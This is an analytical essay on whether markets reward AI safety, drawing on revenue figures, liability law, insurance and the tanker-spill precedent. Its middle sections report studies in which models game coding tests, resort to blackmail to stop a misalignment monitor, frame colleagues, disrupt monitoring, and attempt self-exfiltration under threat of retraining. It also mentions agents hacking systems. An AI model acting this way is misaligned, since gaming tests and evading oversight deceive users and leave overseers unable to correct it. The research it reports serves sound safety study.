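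That is fast growth by ordinary standards but a sharp slowdown for Anthropic. The two figures imply that its revenue rose nearly 150%, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Its growth rate therefore fell by more than two-thirds in the quarter when the incidents became public, which is consistent with customers punishing the company.

Other causes better explain Anthropic's weak months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames models that people liked less than their rivals and terms that let Anthropic keep customers' data. He also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. In his account, Anthropic did badly in those months compared with OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the most notorious of the break-ins. If customers had been punishing developers for the incidents, OpenAI should have suffered at least as much. The press has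 reported large run rates for OpenAI, but they rest on unnamed sources, so the comparison with OpenAI is weaker than the one between Anthropic's own quarters.

If the customers who complained about stored data were objecting to its storage for safety reviews, some of them reacted more strongly to a measure that reduces their own privacy but helps protect strangers than to break-ins at other companies.

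Anthropic's largest customers showed no sign of going elsewhere in large numbers. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now paying nine times as much in total, even after subtracting revenue lost from those who left or cut back. The measure covers a whole year, most of it before July, and with so much growth, a few customers could have left in anger without lowering it noticeably. About 11,900 customers, each paying at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of revenue. Customers that large may have built Claude into their products and need months to replace it, so any reaction to the summer's events might not appear in the accounts until 2027.

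In March, an angry ChatGPT user could switch to a company that had refused what OpenAI had agreed to. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all had incidents, so a customer who wanted to punish one of them would have had to reward another or do without the most capable models.

The security firms that Alspach interviewed were not telling clients to change developer. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said that businesses could not expect AI companies to police themselves in the way every organisation would want. He and others recommended that clients find out which agents they were running, limit what those agents could reach, and keep records of what they did. The firms sell such services, so they have an interest in recommending them, but companies were already putting similar limits on their own agents. These controls protect a business from the agents it runs itself,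 so they would not have helped Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents running in a developer's test.

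## Does the safety that customers pay for also protect everyone else?

A customer who buys safety for herself may also protect strangers. A driver who fits better brakes because she fears a crash is less likely to hit a pedestrian. If AI safety works like brakes, it hardly matters that buyers give little weight to other people's losses, because the safety they buy for themselves protects everyone. But it might work like a heavier car, which protects the buyer and puts other people in more danger.

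### The sellers' case

Anthropic's founders argue that safety and sales mostly go together. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told students at Stanford's business school in 2026 that most of its revenue comes from businesses, which are wary of risk and don't want a model that makes things up. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said in the interview (McDowell 2026). In her view, safety and sales had been "100% in alignment" until recently.

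Her brother Dario, the chief executive, speaks of "synergies" between safety research and models that companies like. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, gives two examples of safety research that businesses care about: alignment (making a model follow human intentions) and interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it gives a certain answer). A Salesforce manager told Kahn that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals.

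The Amodeis are selling the product they describe, and Kahn offers another explanation for its success. He writes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma chose it for a product that writes code, and Microsoft switched to it for spreadsheets and presentations. Rival models were considerably cheaper, but most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. This demand for accuracy does not show that businesses would pay to protect anyone else, even though Anthropic's executives say accuracy and safety are almost inseparable.

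When the Stanford interviewer asked Daniela Amodei what she meant by safety, she mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare, child safety and misinformation. When she explained why safety is good for business, she mentioned made-up facts and harmful answers to the customer's own questions. The harms on the first list would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from Anthropic.

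Remarks by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei also count against the optimistic case. In February 2026, he said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work, which he thought went beyond what other companies did (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). If all of that work paid for itself, it would have eased the pressure. The remark is partly a boast, so it's weak evidence of how much the work costs. But according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei was already worried at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety.

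Even safety that buyers want can be hard to advertise. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate buyers but frighten the general public. She compares the company with the airlines. Although passengers wanted safe flights, by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might make people think of crashes. A safety rating might also alarm someone who had never thought about the danger. Gioino cites polls showing that Americans distrust AI, but these polls can't establish that Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust, and Claude gained users quickly after Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon.

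### Cheating on tests

Coding is the clearest example of how one fix could protect both customers and strangers. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Some models learn to pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the program may quit before the tests run, or recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers. A customer who asks for payroll software and gets a program that only passes its tests has a selfish reason to switch developers.

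Developers do try to stop reward hacking. Anthropic (2025) included tests for it in its safety report on the Claude 4 models. According to *Claude 4*, a summary of that report, Claude Opus 4 wrote test answers directly into its programs 67% less often on average than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A model that learns to cheat on code can behave worse in ways unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini. The version trained with a weak grader learned to cheat, and the one trained with a strong grader did not. During training, the cheating model's scores for deception and for sabotaging human oversight rose, while the other model's scores fell.

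Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this more closely with Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then looked for misbehaviour elsewhere:

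- An automated auditor held long conversations with the model and tried to draw out bad behaviour.
- In one scenario, the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this.
- In another, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

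Models that had learned to cheat scored worse on a combined measure of these tests than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. This is good evidence for the optimistic case. A developer that closes loopholes because programmers complain about fake solutions may also get a model less inclined to blackmail people. However, the evidence comes from one model and from invented scenarios, and the researchers had told the model how to cheat.

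The experiment also shows that a training method can benefit strangers without benefiting customers. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Another team found no measurable benefit from this method on other models, so it may not always work. Where it does work, a developer could use it to protect strangers while customers still got programs that fake their results.

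### How far customers' demands reach

Economists call two goods joint products when making one also makes the other, as raising sheep yields both wool and mutton. If reliability and protection for strangers are joint products, customers pay for both, but only until they have enough reliability. Suppose closing some loopholes costs a developer $10 million, is worth $12 million to its customers and spares strangers $50 million of harm. The developer does it. A second round of work would also cost $10 million and would spare strangers another $30 million of harm, but customers already find the model good enough, so it is worth only $2 million to them. The developer doesn't do the second round, although its total benefit would be about three times its cost.

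Reliability can also make a model more dangerous, because making an AI system easier for its user to control protects third parties only if the user means them no harm. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, told Kahn that customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", and fraudsters want the same thing from a model. Anthropic's team that investigates suspicious users caught North Koreans using Claude to get jobs at American companies by fraud and Chinese hackers using it against infrastructure in Vietnam, and a more obedient Claude would have served both groups better.

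Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview behaved well but had dangerous abilities. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's own tests, compares how often it and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks with no honest solution. Testers ran each task with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Tasks with no honest solution | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
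| Coding, told not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen, no instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, told not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated less on the coding tasks than any earlier Claude model, so by this measure customers should have trusted it most. Yet Anthropic held back models of this class because they could be useful in cyber warfare. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that the conflict between safety and sales was now about time. She said customers would all love to use the model, but the company needed longer to make it safe, and telling them so was uncomfortable. Holding the model back until people had patched the software it could attack protected anyone who used that software, including many customers. But a customer who alone had early access would still get that protection, so each customer had a reason to ask for early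 access.

Demand for safety work therefore depends on whom it benefits. Some of it benefits both customers and third parties, some benefits almost only third parties, and some protects third parties but leaves customers worse off.

| Who wants it | Example | What most customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and strangers | Training a model not to cheat on code | Software that works |
| Customers and strangers | Stopping users from tricking a company's chatbot into hate speech or leaking secrets | Protection for the company's name and data |
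| Strangers | Leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data | Nothing, and some biologists get a less useful model |
| Strangers | Investigating users who may be criminals | Very little, unless they are the criminals' targets |
| Strangers | Removing a willingness to sabotage oversight that appears only in rare situations | Nothing they would notice |
| Strangers, against customers' wishes | Filters that also block harmless requests | Interruptions |
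| Strangers, against customers' wishes | Delaying a powerful model | A worse model for longer |

Some safety work may protect both customers and everyone else. Kahn reports that many business customers thought Claude was harder to trick into ignoring its rules, whether to reveal company secrets, write hate speech or explain how to make a biological weapon. If one training method makes a model resist all of these tricks, a company that only wants to keep its secrets also pays for protection against weapons. But Anthropic also uses separate filters on what users ask and what Claude answers, and a developer can filter some subjects and not others. A company worried only about its secrets has no reason to pay for a filter on biological weapons.

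### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy gives the economics of work that serves both groups its most exact treatment, in the model of competing firms, such as travel agencies, that share one provider's language model and bear the cost of its accidents. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm separately bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
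3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit at each step and can foresee what the others will do later. Both the provider and the firm add to the effective amount of safety data, which determines how much accidents cost the firm:

*n = k + p^ρ*

Here *k* is the amount of data the firm adds and *p* is the amount the provider has used. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own.

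Each firm has a target for *n* and adds only what the provider has left undone. Suppose the target is 10,000. If the provider's work counts for 6,000, the firm adds 4,000. If the provider raises its share to 8,000, the firm adds 2,000 and the total stays the same. Extra work by the provider saves the firms money, but it makes the product safer only once the provider's share passes 10,000.

The target is usually higher than the one that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm that cuts its accident costs also takes customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole only sees them move. Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

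*(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)*

where *m* is the number of firms and *γ* measures how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With five firms and *γ* at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that training can remove, each firm's target is then about 53% higher than the industry would choose. When the firms' products are very similar, the target can even exceed the level that is best for firms and their customers together. With five firms this happens once *γ* passes about 0.6.

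The provider may do too little training because it pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $100,000 and save each of four agencies $40,000. If the provider can bargain for half of any gain, it would collect only $80,000 of the $160,000 saved, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying $25,000 each to get it done, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much training to do. If there were ten agencies instead of four, the provider would collect $200,000 and do the training.

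More competition among the firms therefore has mixed effects. Training becomes more worthwhile for the provider because it can serve more firms at once, but each firm earns less and sets a lower target for itself. The provider trains more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay by usage, since usage fees make every extra sale more expensive for the firm. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and expects the same amount of safety work at lower fees, as long as firms can't switch freely between them.

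This supports the optimistic case for everyday errors, because competition can push firms to spend more on safety than they would jointly like. But a level of safety that is too high for travel agencies' profits might still be too low for travellers. In an extension, Tsoy includes harm to the agencies' customers in the model, and even then the best level of safety spending doesn't always rise. This is because safer AI lowers the firms' costs, so they serve more people, each of whom is still exposed to the accidents that training can't prevent.

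The model sets catastrophic risks aside and also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. A filter that blocks a chemist's harmless question does make the product less useful, so we can't infer from the results whether firms would pay for such a filter.

### Good behaviour where customers can see it

A model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in rare, high-stakes situations will sell as well as a safe one. The capable but power-seeking systems that Carlsmith fears could find buyers this way.

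Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests to a model and sees no serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 for requests like its own. But it had only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million requests. If all the developer's customers together send a billion requests a day, that failure happens about 100 times a day, and almost every customer would still be satisfied.

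Some failures might never occur in ordinary use. In the blackmail test, the model read that the company was about to install a monitor that could expose the model, and very few companies will ever put their AI system in that situation. Seeing the model write a million payroll programs would tell a customer almost nothing about what it would do there. A professional tester can create that situation on purpose, and a rating could report the result, but a customer who wants payroll software has little reason to read the rating.

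The summary of Anthropic's Claude 4 tests describes a model that did well on behaviour customers notice and badly in an extreme situation. Claude Opus 4 cheated much less on code than its predecessor. But in an invented scenario that threatened it with retraining for a mercenary group, it tried to copy itself to an outside server without permission, though it didn't hide what it was doing. When testers told it to carry out a harmful task in secret and let a monitor read its reasoning, it never succeeded, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had succeeded 12% of the time. So Opus 4 may have been easier to catch than Sonnet 3.7, although no customer chose it for that reason.

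Jose and Stastny found that a model can also give reassuring answers about itself and still turn out badly. Before teaching some copies of Llama to cheat, they trained them on about 56,000 invented documents describing cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They hoped these copies would then learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, as the copies told that cheating was acceptable had done. The copies trained on the documents did speak well of cheating, and held to that view when an opponent argued with them.

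But after learning to cheat, the copies that had read the documents became more misaligned than copies that had not. Their combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Even before learning to cheat, the copies that had read the documents were more willing to disrupt the monitoring system. Only the blackmail scenario revealed this change, so a customer, or a tester who skipped that scenario, would have missed it.

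This only partly matches the situation Carlsmith fears, because the trouble mostly appeared after further training, and a developer could run more tests then. But it shows that asking a model about its views is a poor way to predict what it will become.

In the experiments on cheating, bad traits appeared together, so customers who punish a developer for fake test results may also be punishing it for a tendency to sabotage. But customers can't rely on this link to select a trustworthy model by looking only at its code. The traits separated when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, and again when the invented documents made the model more willing to disrupt a monitor before it had learned to cheat at all.

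### Evidence that would decide between the two cases

The most useful experiment would start with a model that has already learned to cheat and become misaligned. A developer would train it to stop the cheating that customers notice, then rerun the blackmail and framing tests. The results would show whether customers who pay to remove the cheating also remove the wider misalignment, which would protect everyone, or only get a model that looks better. The o3-mini comparison doesn't answer this, because the well-behaved model had a strong grader from the start and never learned to cheat.

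Testers could also compare many models from different developers. If the optimistic case is right, models that rarely cheat or invent facts will also behave well in rare situations that customers never see. The comparison would have to separate what a model is willing to do from what it is able to do. Mythos Preview cheated less than earlier models, but it was more dangerous in the wrong hands because it was better at hacking, and making it more honest would not reduce that danger.

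Sales would be harder to interpret, since Claude's customers got both a strong coding model and a developer known for caution. The clearest test would compare two models that are equally good at the customer's work, cost the same and cheat equally rarely, but differ in how well they protect outsiders. Developers could also publish what they spend on safety work that customers don't notice or don't want. If the market rewarded that spending, developers that spent more on it should gain customers from equally capable rivals. Amodei thinks that Anthropic does more safety work than other companies, but nobody outside the companies can check this because developers don't publish comparable figures.

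## What would make buyers or sellers carry the cost?

The manager who chose between AI systems A and B turned down the safer one for a reason that a law could remove. System B costs $50,000 a year more, but she will pay at most $33,500, because $70,000 of the $100,000 of harm it prevents would fall on outsiders, whose losses she counts at 5 cents on the dollar. Suppose a new law makes her company pay for half of the harm to outsiders. Her ceiling becomes

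$30,000 + $35,000 + (0.05 × $35,000) = $66,750,

and she buys B. She cares no more about strangers than before, and nobody has improved the rating.

The law works here because the company can afford the damages. Suppose instead that the $70,000 is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs outsiders $700 million, and that the company is liable for all of it but owns only $20 million. It can't lose more than it owns, so B saves it just $2,000 a year in expected damages. Outsiders would bear the other $68,000, and her ceiling is

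$30,000 + $2,000 + (0.05 × $68,000) = $35,400.

She buys A. Higher damages wouldn't change her mind, because a bankrupt company couldn't pay them. Full liability would change her mind only if the company had about $174 million to lose.

### The user or the maker?

Air Canada, the deployer, had to pay for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask when the developer should pay instead. In their model, an expert such as a doctor can consult an AI system before choosing between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a patient. The expert can put effort into checking the AI's advice, and the developer can spend money to make it more reliable, but the expert can't see how much the developer has spent.

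An invented example shows how liability affects the checking. A surgeon earns $10,000 more from operating than from prescribing a drug. The operation goes wrong for one patient in five, at a cost to that patient of $200,000. Without more information, the expected harm is $40,000, so she shouldn't operate. An AI system gives her a correct recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. When it recommends operating, there is a 13.5% chance that it guessed.

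If the surgeon is liable, a check that always exposed a guess would be worth about $4,050 to her, because in 13.5% of cases it would save her from an operation on which she expects to lose $30,000. If the developer is liable, the check is worth nothing to her unless she cares about the patient or her reputation. She keeps her $10,000 however the operation turns out, and a check could only stop her from earning it.

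Making users liable encourages them to check an AI system's output, but it gives the developer no reason to make the system more accurate, because users can't see the improvement. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be the better rule only if it gets users to check. Once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, they would put liability on the developer. They also find that developer liability can discourage people from using AI. A doctor who knows she won't check the output and fears for her reputation may prefer not to use AI.

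Hay and Spier (2005) found that making users liable is enough if they can pay for all the harm they cause and can see what manufacturers spend on safety. If users can't pay, as the manager can't, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. A's developer would then owe $680 million after the disaster, an expected cost of $68,000 a year. If it added that to A's price, A would cost $18,000 more than B, and she would buy B even if she ignored the harm to strangers.

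Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against developer liability in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*. He was criticizing a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Economists usually want liability to fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. He argues that a brokerage with a compliance team knows what it plans to do and can get legal advice, whereas a developer would have to guard against every possible violation by every user. Claimants would still prefer to sue the developer because it has more money, so developers would regularly pay for what their users did. Solowey also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks full liability for everything AI systems produce would probably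 bankrupt their providers.

The argument is strong for a stockbroker but weaker for a criminal. The amateur who hacked 14 companies with AI agents wanted to do the harm and probably could not have paid for it, so the developer may have been able to prevent it most cheaply. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), American law keeps the operator of a nuclear plant liable for harm that other people cause if the operator failed to provide adequate security. A similar rule would make AI developers pay for misuse only when their safeguards were poor.

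Cowen's worry is harder to answer. It may be right for a company to fail if its product does more harm than customers would pay to put up with, but some of AI's benefits also go to people who never paid for it. A developer that pays for all the harm without being paid for those benefits might drop a product that does more good than harm.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has moved some of the cost to sellers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, counts software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defective ones, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. The injured person still has to know which product caused the harm, so the directive would do little for the pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudulent letter. The EU withdrew a broader proposal that would have presumed AI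 operators at fault for many kinds of damage.

In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly have to sue under existing law. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in August that courts were unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they saw AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its system. American courts have also typically treated software as a service, which puts it outside the usual rules for defective products. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that makers of self-driving cars escaped liability in most cases until a jury found against Tesla in August 2025. Solowey points out that even where product liability applies, most states limit it to injuries and damaged property, so it usually wouldn't cover victims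 of fraud, who tend to lose only money.

It can also be unclear whom to sue. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. That person could blame the user, the maker of the model, the company that turned it into an agent, or the cloud provider that ran it.

Negligence law may still be stricter than it looks, because a company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case that a tugboat owner lost because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that sank. A developer that skipped a cheap, well-known safeguard might lose for the same reason. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk already carry some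 legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care.

### When the loss is too big for one company

Making the developer cover what users can't pay only helps if the developer has enough money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies should pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, whose guaranty associations pay claims when a member becomes insolvent. Riskier AI companies would owe a larger share, much as riskier American banks pay more for deposit insurance.

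Take the developer worth $1 trillion that refused a $20 billion delay because cutting the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point was worth only $10 billion to it. Suppose the disaster would cost $16 trillion, which is one estimate of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. If four rivals worth $4 trillion in total were liable for the damages the developer couldn't pay, they would lose everything in a disaster, so the same cut in risk would be worth $40 billion to them. They would have a strong reason to press the developer to delay, or even pay it to do so. This would be a Coase bargain, and it would be far easier to arrange among five companies that know one another than among a million strangers. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that the companies could make such agreements safely.

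The usual objection to sharing losses is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else pays part of the cost. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible company pay everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He adds that a company that can't pay already shifts the cost of its risks onto victims, and that its rivals can monitor it better than victims can.

Friedman's formula for each company's share is a weaker part of the proposal, because it would use measures such as computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a company's size much more than its caution. A large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Even with pooling, $11 trillion of the harm in the example would go uncompensated, and after a disaster that killed everyone there would be nobody to sue. Friedman accepts that the scheme depends on courts finding the first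 company liable, which is far from certain under current American law.

Compulsory insurance is a more familiar answer, and most drivers have to buy it. Suppose the manager's company must insure against the whole $700 million. If the insurer knows that A is riskier, it will charge about $70,000 a year more to cover A, before adding its own costs. Her ceiling for B then rises to $100,000, which is what B is worth to society. If the insurer can't tell the systems apart, it will charge the same for both, and her ceiling will fall to $30,000. That is lower than with no law, because the insurer will compensate the victims and she no longer has a reason to pay extra for their sake.

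Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who responded to higher premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. Cyber insurers charge less to companies with good security and may refuse those with bad security. But Tomei and colleagues think AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily predict how a model will behave, the law on who pays for harm is unsettled, and many companies rely on the same few models. Insurers stay solvent because their customers' losses don't all come at once, but a fault in a popular model could cause claims in many industries on the same day.

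Some insurers may therefore prefer to exclude AI losses. An exclusion returns the cost to the buyer, which gives a wealthy company good reason to choose a safer system. But the manager's company would be back at a ceiling of $35,400, and the victims would lose their compensation. If every insurer excluded AI, a law requiring insurance would amount to a ban. The United States avoided this with nuclear power by capping liability at the most insurance the industry could buy. Kierans and colleagues say the cap ensures that victims would be paid quickly, but the damage from a reactor could exceed it.

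### What happened to oil tankers

Oil shipping is the closest test of what buyers do when the law changes who pays for harm. The buyer is an oil company that hires a tanker, the seller is the shipowner, and the third parties are the people whose beaches get polluted. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act exposed shipowners to potentially unlimited liability and made voyages to the United States almost uninsurable, according to *Defining Quality Bulk Tonnage* (Thanopoulou and Gardner, 2012).

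The Act didn't make most oil companies pay for spills, so freight rates can't show whether buyers who bear the cost will pay for safety. The U.S. Code (2011) defines a vessel's owner or operator as anyone "owning, operating, or chartering by demise, the vessel". A demise charterer takes over the whole ship and runs it as its own. A company that hires a ship and its crew for one voyage isn't covered. A 2010 amendment recorded in the U.S. Code added the owner of the oil, but only for oil carried in certain single-hull tankers after that year. The 1990s therefore show what happens when the seller becomes liable and most buyers don't.

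Tanker charterers preferred safer ships but didn't clearly pay more for them. In 1996 a panel of London tanker brokers told an American committee that a charterer with a free choice would take the youngest and soundest ship available "whilst paying the same 'market' freight rate". Porter, who wrote on the panel's behalf in *Letter to the Committee from R.W. Porter* (1996), described this evidence as anecdotal. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Spokesman Warns of Faults in U.S. Oil Pollution Law*, a spokesman complained of oil companies' "refusal to pay for quality", though the industry he represented stood to gain from higher rates.

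Thanopoulou and Gardner reviewed the early research and found that no study had confirmed a clear split between markets for good and bad ships. The studies mostly measured quality by age, counting a ship under 15 years old as good, so they could have missed a premium for well-maintained older ships. Large modern tankers did earn more than old ones on voyages west from the Arabian Gulf.

| Average daily earnings | Older tankers | Modern tankers | Difference |
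|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $15,492 | $21,500 | $6,008 (39%) |
| 1997 | $24,850 | $31,000 | $6,150 (25%) |

The difference is large, but it hardly changed in dollars while older tankers' earnings rose by 60%. A fixed saving in running costs, such as fuel, would produce that pattern without any charterer paying for safety, so the difference may not be a premium for quality.

One of the studies they reviewed, by Tamvakis, compared rates before and after the Act. The extra payment was more significant for tankers that accepted cargoes for the United States, and with them the risk of unlimited liability, than for tankers of higher quality. So buyers probably paid part of the cost of liability through higher rates. But if safe and unsafe ships earn the same extra payment, the buyer saves nothing by choosing a safe one. The safe ship's owner benefits, by collecting the extra payment and expecting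 fewer spills.

The market might also have removed a premium soon after it appeared. Strandenes (1999), in *Is there potential for a two-tier tanker market?*, simulated the tanker trade and found that the Act alone would not raise rates for ships that met its requirements. Demand for good tankers would first have to grow by 30%, and the premium would then last only three to five years, because higher rates would lead owners to order new ships. Sellers could then no longer charge more for safety, but people on the coast would benefit from a safer fleet. By the late 2000s, freight rates varied with a ship's age and hull type, but the law was also forcing owners to replace single hulls with double ones.

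Charterers seem to have become more interested in good ships after a spill hurt another charterer. In December 1999 the Erika, a 25-year-old tanker chartered by the oil company TotalFina, broke in two and polluted French beaches. The next month, charterers rushed to hire modern tankers in the Gulf, and the rate to Japan rose from $5.25 to $7.00 a ton in two days, according to Marine Link's *Key Mideast Markets Surge On Erika Factor* (2000). A broker attributed the rise partly to the Erika and partly to a rush to book February cargoes. Oil companies could see from TotalFina's case that the public would blame the company that hired the ship, whether or not it was legally liable.

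Meanwhile, large spills became rarer in American waters. From 1991 to 1995 none exceeded a million gallons, and records going back to 1973 show no similar period, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). Such spills had averaged about one a year. If that rate had continued and spills were independent of one another, the chance of none in five years would have been about 1%. But the rate may already have been falling, and the Act also began to phase in double hulls, so liability can't explain the whole drop. Insurance recovered too. *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (Letourneau, 2024) reports that the clubs through which shipowners insure one another have since offered up to $1 billion of pollution cover.

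The tanker case is encouraging because the sellers' liability seems to have reduced harm to third parties even though buyers paid little or nothing extra for safer ships. But an oil slick is much easier to trace to a ship than a fraudulent letter is to an AI model. When nobody can trace a harm, buyers or sellers have to bear the cost before it happens.

### Rules that apply before the harm

The simplest such rule is a minimum standard that forbids system A. It works even if the company has no money and the victims never learn what harmed them. It also keeps other buyers from taking up the harmful product when one buyer gives it up. Standards needn't cost buyers much. When South Korea banned tankers more than 20 years old from its waters, Porter saw no definite evidence that freight rates to Korea had changed.

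A standard can be too strict, however. If B cost $120,000 more than A, banning A would cost society $120,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm. Standards can also go out of date. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but Friedman warns that newer designs can become just as dangerous below a fixed size. The Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate other models.

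Haykel discusses a softer version, in which companies get immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and publish information about their safety practices. Under such a deal, a company might disclose facts it would otherwise hide from opposing lawyers. But an immune company has no financial reason to do more than the auditors ask, so the audits have to be good.

Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy, and Tomei and colleagues include procurement among the ways markets can govern AI. A public hospital that counted a dollar of harm to local people as a dollar of its own would value B at $100,000 and choose it. The Pentagon did the opposite when it dropped Anthropic. One contract may also matter little to a large developer, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than 80 times the most OpenAI could earn from its Pentagon deal.

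The Pentagon had more influence through its contractors, some of whom also stopped using Claude. A government that bought AI only from developers with good protection for third parties could ask its suppliers to do the same, which would spread the condition well beyond its own contracts. But officials who want the most capable system may resist the condition, and the next government can reverse it.

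A tax can put the cost of harm into the price. If the tax on A were $70,000 a year higher than the tax on B, the manager's ceiling would rise to just over $100,000. Unlike liability, this works for the 1 in 10,000 disaster, because a company that could never pay $700 million can pay $70,000 a year. But somebody has to work out how large the tax should be.

Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect taxes and companies know how to pay them, and that the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority when other bills would need more votes. But the current proposals hardly distinguish between safe and unsafe AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Electricity is easy to measure, and taxing it makes sense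 as a way to help neighbours with higher bills, but the tax would steer the manager towards B only if B used less electricity. A tax on computing could even discourage safety measures, since the filters that catch dangerous requests use computing too. Faivre and Cen also warn that developers could move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that taxes may be a poor way to address some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

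A tax can still help people whose losses nobody can trace. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, the Oil Pollution Act's $1 billion fund drew on a fee of 5 cents a barrel, and spill victims could claim from it if the spiller was unknown or had reached its liability limit. A similar fee on AI services could fund compensation for the pensioner. It wouldn't make models safer unless careful developers paid less.

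### Ratings for people who don't buy AI

Most of these remedies depend on someone knowing how much harm each system does to outsiders. An insurer needs to know this to set a premium, and a government needs to know it to set a fair tax. Liability would give customers a reason to find out, and an accurate rating would show them the results of safety work they can't see.

Such a rating should give separate scores for harm to the customer and harm to others. From a single grade, neither the manager nor an insurer could tell who is likely to suffer the harm. The customer score would cover problems such as invented facts and deleted records, while the other would cover matters such as how readily a model helps a fraudster and whether its agents break into other people's systems.

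If AI raters publish separate scores for harm to customers and harm to others, customers can ignore the second, as car buyers seem to have done with Euro NCAP's pedestrian stars. Raters could copy Euro NCAP's remedy by adding an overall grade that requires a minimum score for harm to others, while still publishing both scores. Customers who bought the top-rated system for their own sake would then also protect other people.

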